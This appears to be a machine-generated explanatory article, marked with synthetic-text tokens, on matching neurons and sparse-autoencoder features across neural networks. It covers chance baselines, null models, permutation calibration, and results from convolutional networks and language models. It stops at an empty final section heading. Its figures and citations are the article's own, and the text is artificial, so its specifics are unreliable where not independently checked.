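# Neuron and sparse-autoencoder feature match rates across models, corrected for chance

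## Matching units across networks, and what chance alone produces

Unit matching compares two separately trained neural networks part by part. A researcher runs the same inputs through both and searches the second network for the closest counterpart of each part of the first. Researchers usually report the result as one number, either the average similarity or the percentage of parts that have a close counterpart. They use these numbers to argue for or against the claim that networks trained on similar data develop the same parts.

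The best match among thousands of candidates will look a little similar even if all of them are unrelated. A match figure therefore means little without a baseline showing what the same search returns when there are no real matches. That baseline is almost exactly zero in some published comparisons, but accounts for nearly the whole figure in others.

### Neurons, features and two measures of similarity

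A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each containing many small computing elements called neurons. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron produces one number per token, its activation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) studied neurons of the usual kind, which take a weighted sum of the numbers that reach their layer, add a constant, and apply a fixed function that pushes negative values towards zero. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, have channels instead. A channel applies one small filter at every position in the image, so it has an activation at each one.

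A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a model storing more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction that spans many neurons and is not quite at right angles to the others.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate these directions. An SAE is a second network that takes a model's activations at one place and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called features. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is its direction in the dictionary, and an activation on each token, which is how much of that direction the SAE used there (usually zero). In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*,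 Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained an SAE with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. When they trained it again and changed only the seed, which sets the random starting point of the run, 30% of the features reappeared.

A "unit" here is a neuron, a convolutional channel or an SAE feature, whichever the researcher is matching. Two runs that differ only in seed are the closest possible comparison, so they give a rough upper limit on how well we can expect units to match across larger changes.

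The most common measure of similarity is activation correlation, the Pearson correlation of two units' activations over the same inputs. For unit i in one network, with activations a, and unit j in the other, with activations b, it is

r(i, j) = mean of (a − mean of a)(b − mean of b), divided by (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of b).

The correlation between two neurons' activations ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores scale, so two neurons can match perfectly even if one's activations are ten times larger than the other's. It works for any two networks that accept the same inputs.

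SAE features can also be compared by decoder cosine, the cosine of the angle between two features' decoder directions. This takes less compute because it needs only the SAEs' weights and no data, but both SAEs have to read the same activation space. The coordinates of two different models have no fixed relation to each other, so a cosine between their features is meaningless. Even within one model, a high cosine shows that two features write in similar directions, but not whether they are active on the same tokens, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out. In practice the two measures often agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares them on two GPT-2 dictionaries, one of 768 features and one of 1,536. Above a cosine of 0.5, one measure accounts for 87% of the variance in the other, which is reassuring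 for close matches but is little evidence about weak ones.

### Two ways to pair units, two kinds of headline figure

Take two networks with three units each, and suppose the correlations between them are these (the numbers are invented):

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Best match takes the largest value in each row. A1 is matched to B1 (0.90), A2 is also matched to B1 (0.80), and A3 is matched to B2 (0.70). The average is 0.80, and B3 is unmatched.

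One-to-one matching uses each unit at most once and chooses the assignment with the largest total. Here, that assignment pairs A1 with B1, A3 with B2, and A2 with the remaining unit, B3, at 0.15. The total is 1.75 and the average is 0.58. Pairing A2 with B1 and A1 with B3 instead would give a total of only 1.60. Real networks have too many possible assignments to try them all, but standard algorithms, of which the Hungarian algorithm is the best known, find the optimum quickly.

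*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) used both rules and noted that best match always totals at least as much as one-to-one matching, since it solves the same problem with fewer constraints. Where the two differ, the one-to-one figure can be much lower. The paper suggests this could happen if, for example, one network used six filters to cover the variety of human faces and the other used five. Five of the six would be paired with their counterparts and the sixth with an almost unrelated filter, although both networks represent the same information about faces. A2 in the table is in the same position as the sixth filter.

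Best match also has a defect, because its score depends on which network the matching starts from. Starting from the B side of the table, the three best matches are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.25, and the average falls from 0.80 to 0.62. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) construct two small networks whose best-match similarity to each other is 0, and a third network, twice as wide, that scores a perfect 1 against both because it contains a match for every unit in each. Their remedy lets each unit split its weight among several partners, but fixes every unit's share of the total in both networks. When the networks are the same size, it reduces to the one-to-one average.

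Some researchers keep only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each unit is the other's best match. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) defines its shared neurons this way. In the table, this rule keeps A1–B1 and A3–B2 and leaves A2 unmatched.

Once units are paired, a paper can report their average similarity or the match rate, which is the share of units whose match passes a stated threshold. An average of 0.5 can mean that every unit matches at 0.5, which gives a match rate of zero at a threshold of 0.7, or that half the units match perfectly and the rest not at all, which gives a match rate of 50%. Real dictionaries can look more like the second case. The GPT-2 comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* shows a cluster of features with near-identical counterparts and a long tail with none. A match rate describes that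 pattern better than an average does, but it depends on the threshold. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts two features as a match at a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more, a cutoff chosen by convention.

For the nine numbers in the table, best match with a threshold of 0.7 gives a match rate of 100%, while one-to-one matching gives an average of 0.58.

### What the best of many unrelated candidates scores

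The measured correlation between two unrelated units over n independent inputs scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which matters little for a single pair. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution for normally distributed data: the squared correlation follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, which has a mean of 1/(n − 1).

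Now let there be M candidates. The probability that any given one reaches a correlation of t by accident is at most about exp(−nt²/2), so the probability that at least one of them does is at most M times that. This product only drops below 1 when t passes √(2 ln M / n), and from there it falls very fast. Hence

expected best match by chance ≤ about √(2 ln M / n).

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a bound of this form for the maximum of any M noisy scores, with an extra term that adds about 4% for the numbers below. Their bound does not require the candidates to be independent, which is useful because neurons in the same network never are. Overlap between candidates lowers the true maximum but does not change the bound.

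The same reasoning works for decoder directions. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives for text embeddings, so the best of M random directions has an expected cosine of at most about √(2 ln M / d) with a given direction. The formulas look alike because a unit's activations over n inputs are a direction in a space with about n dimensions, and correlation is the cosine between two such directions. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) mentions that, for normal data, the best chance correlation corresponds to the smallest angle between the north pole of a sphere and any of M points scattered at random over it.

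The ceiling rises slowly with the number of candidates, M, because it depends on the square root of M's logarithm. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it by a factor of only 1.4. The number of inputs, or dimensions, matters a great deal. Fan and colleagues open with gene data from 90 people and 47,292 candidate measurements. For those numbers, the formula gives an expected correlation of up to about 0.49 between the best single candidate and pure noise.

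Comparisons of language models use far more data. GPT2-medium has 98,304 neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues compared them over 100 million tokens. With M = 98,304, the chance ceiling is √(2 ln M) / √100,000,000 ≈ 4.8 / 10,000, or about 0.0005. Even if the tokens were so repetitive that only 100,000 of them counted as independent, the ceiling would be 0.015, far below a reported correlation of 0.5.

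With M = 131,072 decoder directions in d = 4,096 dimensions, the scale of Paulo and Belrose's Llama dictionary, √(2 ln M) is 4.9 and √d is 64, so the highest cosine expected by chance is about 0.08. That is higher than in the correlation case but far below the usual threshold of 0.7.

A chance baseline for single pairs is too low for best matches, however. In 768 dimensions, three standard deviations is a cosine of 0.108, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* reasonably treats a cosine above that as significant for a given pair. But when a unit is compared with 24,576 random directions, about 33 of them will exceed 0.108 by chance, so the cutoff rules out almost no best matches.

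Mutual nearest neighbours also have a high chance level. In an M by M table of unrelated similarities, a given entry is the largest in both its row and its column with probability 1/(2M − 1), since it must exceed the 2M − 2 other entries in that row and column. There are M² entries, so about M/2 of them qualify. If the similarities are independent, about half of all units will therefore have a mutual nearest neighbour even when the networks share nothing. The rule is a decent filter for weak pairs, but the share of units that pass it is evidence of shared features only if it is well above one half or the similarities of the remaining pairs are themselves high.

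### Where the correlation formula breaks

The cosine formula is based on geometry and is fairly safe if the directions are spread evenly. The correlation formula, like the theory of Fan and colleagues, assumes that inputs are independent and that activations have no extreme values, but language-model data violate both assumptions.

Tokens from the same document share a subject, a style and a language, so they are not independent samples. If a unit for legal prose and a unit for Portuguese surnames both happen to be active throughout a contract of five thousand tokens, that counts as one coincidence. The n in the formula should therefore be closer to the number of documents than to the number of tokens, though nobody knows exactly what it should be. The 0.015 above is also a guess, but it is more realistic than the 0.0005 for this reason.

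The formula underestimates chance correlations more severely when features fire rarely. If a feature fires on 100 tokens out of 100 million, always with the same strength, and is compared with 98,304 unrelated candidates that fire just as rarely, each candidate has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing at least one token with it. Roughly ten candidates will. Sharing one token in a hundred gives a correlation of 0.01, so the best match is almost certain to reach 0.01, about twenty times the formula's ceiling. Unequal activation strengths make the problem worse, since a single very large activation can dominate the correlation, and two features may correlate strongly if their largest spikes coincide on one token.

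SAE features are normally used unevenly. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that the features of a standard SAE split into a rarely used majority and a heavily used minority. This affects how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random choices of k features out of d overlap by about k/(2d − k), measured as a share of all the features in either choice. In that paper's setting, this is 0.067. The formula assumes that every feature is equally likely to be chosen. If the same heavily used minority appears in almost every choice, unrelated choices overlap by more.

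This problem also affects neurons. Gurnee and colleagues report that the neurons that match well across seeds are mostly inactive but occasionally very active, while the inputs to the other neurons' activation functions look close to normally distributed. The formula for chance matches is therefore most reliable for the neurons that nobody claims are shared, and least reliable for the ones that match well. In practice, it is better to measure the chance match rate than to calculate it.

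### Five nulls and the claims they can test

A null is a version of the comparison with the claimed relation removed. Researchers run the same matching on it to see how many matches remain. Five kinds of null appear in the literature, and they are not interchangeable.

| Null | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-permutation: shuffle one network's inputs | Each unit's own activations, rare or not, and the relations among units of one network | The link between the two networks' responses to the same input | The networks have some relation |
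| Rotated-basis: replace one network's units by random mixtures of them | The space the units span | The individual units | The units recur, and not only the space |
| Random-direction: replace one dictionary by random directions | The number of directions and dimensions | The learned directions | Two dictionaries agree more than arbitrary ones would |
| Random-pairing: keep the units, pair them at random | Both sets of units | The choice of partner | The matching finds better partners than a blind draw |
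| Untrained-model: give one or both models random or shuffled weights | The architecture and the statistics of the text | What training added | Training produced the match |

The input-permutation null fixes the formula's failures. A feature that fires on 100 tokens still fires on 100 tokens after the shuffle, with the same spikes, so chance matches occur at the right rate. But shuffling single tokens breaks up documents, which makes the null understate chance matches. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations for such data, either moving whole blocks or shuffling only within them. For text, the natural choice is to swap whole documents of equal length.

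The input-permutation null is also the easiest of the five to beat. Any two networks that read the same text will both react in some way to a full stop, and that relation is enough to beat it. Beating this null shows that the match isn't a chance result of the search, but not that the networks learned the same thing, or that they learned anything at all.

The rotated-basis null, which compares neurons with random mixtures of neurons, sets a harder standard. If two networks encode the same information but spread it over their neurons in unrelated ways, best match will still find moderately similar pairs, because some of the thousands of neurons in the shared space will point in roughly the same direction. Random mixtures of neurons from that space will match equally well. Neurons will match better than mixtures only if the individual neurons recur across networks. Gurnee and colleagues form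 the mixtures with a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation. De Varda and colleagues use exact rotations, which preserve all distances between inputs, and rotate the axes gradually to track how similarity declines.

The rotation removes rare firing as well as the identity of the units, because a mixture of thousands of units is active to some extent on nearly every token, even if each unit is almost always inactive. Rare firing raises chance matches, so in a small sample its removal alone could produce a gap between real and rotated units. A careful study of sparse units would therefore also run the input-permutation null.

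For dictionaries, the level of matching expected by chance depends heavily on how one draws the random directions. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compares the cosines between learned decoder directions with those between independent normal vectors and finds the learned ones only slightly more likely to be high. Normal vectors spread evenly over all dimensions, but the activations of language models do not. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws random directions both evenly over the sphere and with the covariance of real activations. If activations varied mainly within 400 of their 4,096 dimensions, directions drawn with their covariance would have a best-match ceiling of about 0.24, compared with 0.08 for directions drawn evenly. Two dictionaries could then beat the even null simply because the directions in both lie mainly in the dimensions where activations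 vary.

Random pairing is a poor baseline for best-match similarity, because a randomly chosen partner will nearly always be less similar than the best of thousands, even when all of them are unrelated to the unit being matched. It is more useful when researchers pair units by one measure and then test the pairs by another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this with SAEs for image models, testing whether the effect of removing a feature carries over to its match in an SAE trained from another seed. The control keeps every trained SAE and permutes only the matches. According to the paper, it therefore gives the pass rate of a random matching among trained features and does not isolate any effect of having learned the decoder.

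The untrained-model null is the only one of the five that tests whether training produced the match, and its baseline can be high. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, matched image networks one to one. Two networks with random weights scored higher than two trained networks at every width but the narrowest, so one cannot attribute the trained pairs' similarity to training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) runs the same feature search on trained language models and on copies with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the trained models score between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random copies between 0.60 and 0.68. The random copies score above 0.5 because similar tokens enter the network as similar vectors, and some of that similarity passes through the random weights.

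### A baseline that tests nothing

The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. A good matching score should therefore ignore the order, and Khosla and Williams build this requirement into theirs. Reordering one network's units before an optimal matching therefore cannot serve as a baseline. The matching searches over all pairings, and reordering the table's columns doesn't change which pairings are available. In the three-by-three table, exchanging B1 and B3 leaves the best total at 1.75.

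*Linguistic Universals*, a workshop paper by Zhou and Salhan (2025), proposes to train SAEs on language models that each know a single language, match the features one-to-one using translated sentences, and report the average correlation. One of its three baselines shuffles the sentences independently, which is a standard input-permutation null and a sound choice. Another matches a model to a reordered copy of itself. This always gives a correlation of 1, so it is useful as a check on the code or as a ceiling, but it doesn't estimate the correlation expected by chance.

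The remaining baseline is called random feature assignment, and as described it shuffles the feature columns before the matching. Taken literally, this would give the same score as the real comparison, so the reported gain over baseline would be zero however much the languages share. The name suggests that Zhou and Salhan meant to pair features at random, without the optimisation. The paper sets out a plan and has no results, so the problem has not affected any reported score. Before citing a later figure "above random assignment" from this line of work, it would be worth checking the code to see which version produced it.

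### Subtracting the null

The simplest correction is to subtract the average similarity under the null from the average similarity in the real comparison. In a study by de Varda and colleagues, this correction removes much of the measured similarity. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models from six families and compared Pythia-160M, a small open model, with each of the others. For each unit in one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most correlated unit in the other, then measured that pair's correlation on held-out sentences.

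Scoring matches on held-out sentences removes the chance gain from searching many candidates. Pythia-160M has 768 units per layer, and with only 627 sentences, the best of 768 unrelated candidates could score about 0.15 on the sentences used to choose it. Its expected score on fresh sentences is about zero.

That score averages 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference, calculated from the unrounded values, is 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it is positive for all 12 pairs.

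How much similarity remains after correction thus depends on the claim. Shuffling the sentences is the right null for the claim that units in different language models respond to related things. That baseline is near zero, so the 0.27 stands. The claim that individual units recur from model to model requires the rotation null, which leaves only 0.02. The correction can also change how model pairs rank. The two Pythia models that differ only in seed had the highest raw similarity, 0.30, but their drop under rotation was about the same as for pairs from different families. They share more of their space than those pairs do but, on this evidence, not noticeably more of their units.

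One can do the same subtraction unit by unit. Gurnee and colleagues call the result excess correlation, and they use it to decide which neurons of GPT-2 count as universal. For neuron i it is

excess correlation of i = average over the comparison models of (best match of i among the real neurons − best match of i among the rotated neurons).

If a neuron's best matches in four other models have correlations of 0.70, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.65, the average is 0.65. If its best matches among rotated neurons have correlations of 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20, the average is 0.20, and the neuron's excess correlation is the difference, 0.45. The two sets of best matches are comparable only if the rotated layer has as many candidate neurons as the real one.

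Correcting a match rate for chance means subtracting the share of units that pass the same threshold under the null. The null's average can't replace that share, because a null with an average of 0.2 may have no units above 0.5 or a tenth of them, depending on its upper tail. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs pass the output test in three settings, or 11%, 45% and 70%. None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passes, so the null rate is 0% and the correction leaves the three rates unchanged.

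Subtracting a nonzero null rate from the observed match rate underestimates the share of truly matched units, because chance can only add passes among units that have no true counterpart. If a share s of units is truly matched and always passes, and 10% of units pass under the null, the observed rate is s + (1 − s) × 0.10. An observed rate of 30% then gives s = 0.20/0.90, or about 22%, while subtraction gives 20%. The gap widens quickly as the null rate rises. With 60% observed and 50% under the null, subtraction gives 10% and the corrected share is 20%.

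Correcting for chance with random directions can be uninformative when the match threshold is high. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a best-match cosine ceiling near 0.08 and will never reach 0.7, so the correction leaves a match rate at 0.7 unchanged. This result reflects the geometry of high-dimensional space as much as the SAEs. It rules out chance alignment between random directions, but not other explanations, such as two dictionaries agreeing because both describe the same activations.

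### Calibration by permutation

Gröger and colleagues offer a more complete procedure that includes a test. They developed it for measures that compare whole representation spaces. When they applied it to those measures, the apparent convergence of large models disappeared on global measures but remained on local ones. The procedure requires only a function that returns a score, so it also works for matched units.

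The researcher computes the real score, then shuffles the inputs of one network K times and computes the score again after each shuffle. Two quantities come out of this. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

The threshold τ comes from putting all K + 1 scores in order, the real one included, and taking the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. The calibrated score is then

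(real score − τ) / (maximum possible score − τ), or 0 if that is negative.

Suppose the average best match between two networks is 0.30, with K = 199 and α = 0.05. There are then 200 scores, 199 shuffled and one real, and τ is the 190th from the bottom. If τ is 0.12 and no shuffled score reaches 0.30, then p = 1/200 = 0.005 and the calibrated score is (0.30 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12) = 0.20. With the same τ, a perfect match would still score 1, and a real score of 0.10, which is below τ, would become 0.

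The calibrated score subtracts τ, a high percentile of the null, while the simpler correction subtracts the null's mean. For an average over thousands of units, the shuffled scores usually lie close together, so the two corrections give similar results, but for a single unit the shuffled scores spread widely and subtracting τ is much stricter. Because τ also depends on α, Gröger and colleagues advise reporting the p-value with the score.

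Because of the 1 in the numerator, p cannot be zero, and with 199 shuffles it cannot fall below 0.005. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports the smallest p-value its shuffles allow. The paper searches an SAE for the feature whose average activation differs most between two groups of inputs, and finds a difference of 31.55. It then assigns the group labels at random 200 times and repeats the search each time. The largest differences from these shuffles average 1.43, and none is close to 31.55. The p-value is therefore 1/201, just under 0.005, and would have been the same for a real difference of 10.

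That example also follows the most important rule in the procedure, which is that the null must repeat every step of selection. Gröger and colleagues state this rule for layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, so each round of shuffling must apply the same shuffle to every layer, rescore all the layer pairs, and take the highest score. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum fails to correct for the selection. In their simulations, scores corrected that way still rose with the number of layers, although the data were pure noise.

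Matching units involves at least one search, the choice of each unit's partner. The right way to build the null is to shuffle the data and then search all the candidates again. It is wrong to keep the partners found on the real data and only remeasure their correlations after shuffling, which gives a baseline of about zero. With 768 candidates, 627 inputs and no held-out data, repeating the search gives a baseline of up to 0.15. An average best match of 0.15 may therefore be no better than chance, though it would look overwhelming against a baseline of zero. If the researchers also tried several layers, dictionary sizes or thresholds and reported the best, the null should include those searches too.

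Testing a summary statistic, such as the match rate or the average over all neurons, takes a few hundred shuffles, far fewer than testing neurons individually. At α = 0.05, about 4,900 of GPT2-medium's 98,304 neurons would pass a permutation test even if the networks shared nothing. Using a Bonferroni correction to guard against even one false positive would require p-values near 0.0000005, and therefore about two million shuffles, each with a full search for matches.

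The same p-value calculation works with random rotations in place of shuffled inputs. One could rotate a network's units 199 times and see where the real units rank among the 200 scores. If the network's axes were arbitrary, the real units would be one more random draw, equally likely to take any rank, so the p-value would still be valid. However, it would test whether the units are special rather than whether the networks are related.

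A small p-value does not measure the size of an effect. In the comparison of 12 language models, de Varda and colleagues report p = 0.0005 for the drop under rotation. This is the lowest value their test can return with 12 pairs, and it occurs when all 12 differ in the same direction. A drop of 0.2 would have given the same p-value as the 0.02 they found.

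## Matched units in convolutional networks

The method goes back to 2015, when Li and colleagues trained the same image network four times, changing only the random seed, and looked for each unit's counterpart in another copy. The network was a close variant of AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. The four copies classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, so the differences between their units had almost no effect on performance.

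The original AlexNet split some layers into two separate groups of channels to fit on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed the split so that any grouping they found would come from training rather than from the hardware.

They ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through the copies and correlated channels in the same layer between copies, counting each position in each image as one observation. Conv1 has 96 channels on a 55 by 55 grid, so each channel has about 150 million observations. They paired units both by best match and by one-to-one matching, and published pairings only for the first two copies.

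In conv1, the best-match correlations range from near 1 down to about 0.3. For most units, especially those that match well, the two rules give the same partner. The average correlation is highest in conv1 and lowest in conv4. The share of units whose best match exceeds 0.5 is 83% in conv1, 63% in conv2, 37% in conv3, 8% in conv4 and 25% in conv5. Li and colleagues describe conv5 as one of the two best-matched layers, but its share at this threshold is lower than that of conv2 or conv3. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably, while other features appear in some networks but not others.

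Correlation detects only linear relations, so they repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation narrows down the other's, whatever the shape of the relation. They estimated it from 60,000 sampled activations, sorted into bins that each held 5% of the values, with an extra bin for the many values at or near zero. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same, so the choice of similarity measure is unlikely to explain the result.

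### The missing baseline

Li and colleagues did not compare their figures with a chance baseline, but one is easy to calculate for the input-permutation null. If each image counts as a single independent input, because neighbouring positions in a photograph resemble each other, the chance ceiling for the best correlation among 96 candidates is √(2 ln 96 / 50,000), or about 0.014. The weakest conv1 matches are about twenty times higher, so nearly every match in the study exceeds what this null would produce.

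The level of the rotated-basis null depends on how many dimensions the activations occupy. The table below illustrates this with calculated, not measured, values. The calculation assumes that conv1 encodes the same information in both copies, that the activations vary equally in some number of dimensions and not at all in the rest, and that the second copy's 96 units point in random directions within those dimensions. No unit then has a true counterpart, and the correlation between two units is the cosine between two random directions.

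| Dimensions that carry the variance | Expected best match | Units with a match above 0.5 | Units with a match above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.45 | 18% | 0% |
| 15 | 0.61 | 90% | 1% |

The weakest conv1 matches, at about 0.3, could therefore occur without shared units, but the matches near 1 could not, even with the fewest dimensions in this range.

The 83% match rate is harder to judge because the chance rate depends on how many dimensions the variance occupies. If it occupies all 96, chance explains none of the matches. If it occupies 30, the chance rate is 18%, and the corrected share of truly matched units is (83 − 18)/(100 − 18), or about 79%. If it occupies 15, random directions would pass the threshold more often than the real units did, so the match rate would be no evidence of shared units.

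Conv4 has 384 candidates, and by the same calculation, about 45 equal dimensions would put 8% of units above 0.5 by chance, which is the rate Li and colleagues found. A few of those matches may still be real, but we can't tell from the rate alone.

### Measuring the drop under rotation

Rotating real activations removes the need for these assumptions. Khosla and Williams did this with small image networks. They picked a random rotation, turned one network's axes towards it in small steps, and rescored the match at each step. If the two networks' axes were unrelated, the score would stay flat on average.

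Instead, it fell steadily in both early and late layers. This happened for two seeds of ResNet20, for ResNet20 against VGG16 (both standard convolutional designs), and for networks trained on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Khosla and Williams concluded that individual units recur at above-chance levels across changes in seed, architecture and training data.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, measured the drop in larger networks. They took pairs of networks that differed only in seed, recorded each channel's activation at the centre of the image, and matched the channels one to one. They scored the matches on held-out images using five-fold cross-validation. Then they applied a full random rotation to one network's channels and matched again. The table gives the lowest and highest average correlation among each network's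 layers.

| Network | Training images | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.247 to 0.752 | 0.215 to 0.689 |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.254 to 0.828 | 0.242 to 0.828 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.277 to 0.769 | 0.239 to 0.661 |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.273 to 0.758 | 0.231 to 0.684 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
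| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |

The extremes of the two columns may come from different layers, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the drop in any particular layer. Kapoor and colleagues report the smallest and largest drop per network as percentages, which are 10% and 202% for ResNet18 on ImageNet. These percentages must be relative to the rotated score, because a positive score cannot drop by more than 100% of itself without turning negative. A difference of 202% means the original units scored three times as high as the rotated ones. Given that ratio and the ranges in the table, the layer must have scored at least 0.46 before rotation and at most 0.24 after it, and the gap must be at least 0.31.

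That large effect comes from the most favourable layer. Rotation reduced similarity in every layer of all four ImageNet networks, though in ResNet50 the smallest reduction was under 3%. In one layer of ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100, the rotated units matched slightly better than the real ones.

The rotated scores also bear on the dimension problem, because their maxima on ImageNet lie between 0.56 and 0.74, well above what the calculation gives for 30 dimensions. These networks have 64 channels in their first layers, where alignment is strongest, and an average best score of 0.58 among 64 candidates corresponds to about 15 equal dimensions. The rotated scores come from one-to-one matching, so the real number of dimensions may be even smaller. If the conv1 layer that Li and colleagues studied was similar, their 0.5 threshold was too low to distinguish shared units from a shared space, and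 only matches above about 0.8 are reliable evidence of shared units.

The size of the drop is uncertain for two reasons. Kapoor and colleagues describe only one random rotation per layer, so it is unclear how much a second rotation would change the score. They also seem to have rotated the responses without first putting the channels on the same scale. Li and colleagues found that the average activations of channels within one layer differ by a factor of ten to a hundred. A random mixture of such channels consists mostly of the few strongest, so a weak channel can lose its match just because the mixtures contain so little of its signal. Giving every channel the same variance before rotating would show how much of the drop comes from these differences in scale.

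### Why convolutional units might recur

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, randomly rotated their output and retrained the layers above. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after retraining without the rotation. The rotated units were less interpretable, but the network could use them almost as well as the originals.

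The non-linear functions between layers may explain why separately trained networks settle on similar axes. Brown and colleagues consider a two-layer network with no such function. If the first layer's output is rotated, the second layer can undo the rotation and the network computes the same thing, so nothing in it favours one set of axes over another. Khosla and Williams point out that real networks apply a function such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each unit separately. A rotation before the ReLU changes which values it sets to zero, and the next layer cannot in general undo that.

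This account fits another result from Kapoor and colleagues. They ran the rotation test on vision transformers, image models built like language models, and found no detectable difference between original and rotated axes in any layer. They take this to mean that convolutional networks converge on shared units and transformers do not. But where they measured may matter as much as the architecture. They compared the class token, a summary vector that passes from layer to layer, and a transformer applies no ReLU-like function directly to that vector. The test did not cover the neurons inside the transformer's layers, which do have such a function.

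The effect does not require labels. When Kapoor and colleagues trained ResNet50 on ImageNet without them, rotation lowered the average match by 15%. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, reports consistent axes between networks that differ in architecture and training objective, and even between networks and brains. It gives no figures, so it does not show how much similarity remains after correction for chance.

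### Groups of units

A unit with no single match in another copy of the network may still correspond to a group of units there. Li and colleagues found four units in one copy and three in another that all responded to green objects.

Li and colleagues tested the idea more generally with a linear map that predicts each channel in one copy from the channels of the other, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In conv1, about five channels were enough to predict one, with an error of 0.235 versus 0.170 for an unpenalised map. In conv2, two or three were enough. They concluded that small groups of units span the same space in both copies, although the individual units differ.

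The maps for conv3 to conv5 predicted poorly even with no penalty. A light penalty reduced their error, which is odd because an unpenalised map can use any weights that a penalised one can. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation with this much data. The maps may have been badly trained, a possibility Li and colleagues also raise.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) defines a match between a group of units in one network and a group in another. Two groups match if, for every unit in either group, a weighted sum of the units in the other group reproduces that unit's activation vector with an error of at most a fraction ε of the vector's length.

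Combining two such matches gives another match, so there is always a single largest one. To find it, Wang and colleagues start with all units in both networks, delete any unit that the remaining units in the other network cannot reproduce, and repeat until no more can be deleted. The score is the share of units that remain.

The study trained five networks per setting, using VGG and ResNet designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the matching score was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input and, in the more accurate networks, near the output, but even in those layers few small groups of units matched, and almost no single units did. Chance matches can only raise the score, so a score near zero needs no correction for chance.

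Wang and colleagues use a far stricter criterion than Li and colleagues, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. If two units correlate at r, the best prediction of one from the other leaves an error of √(1 − r²) times its length. This conversion is approximate here because it assumes activations with their averages subtracted, and Wang and colleagues do not subtract them. A pair at 0.5, which just passes the threshold of Li and colleagues, leaves an error of 0.87, and even a pair at 0.9 leaves 0.44. Deleting a unit can also lead to further deletions, because that unit can no longer help reproduce the others.

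In some of the same architectures, Kapoor and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's channels from the other's. The predictions' correlations with the real activations stayed above 0.5 even in deep layers. A prediction that correlates at 0.7 with the real activation captures half its variance but leaves an error of 0.71, so the same layer can score well on average correlation and near zero on subspace matching. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks learn different representations or subspace matching is the wrong measure. The regression results suggest that deep layers share a good deal of information, but not precisely enough to match at any small ε.

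### Edge and colour filters

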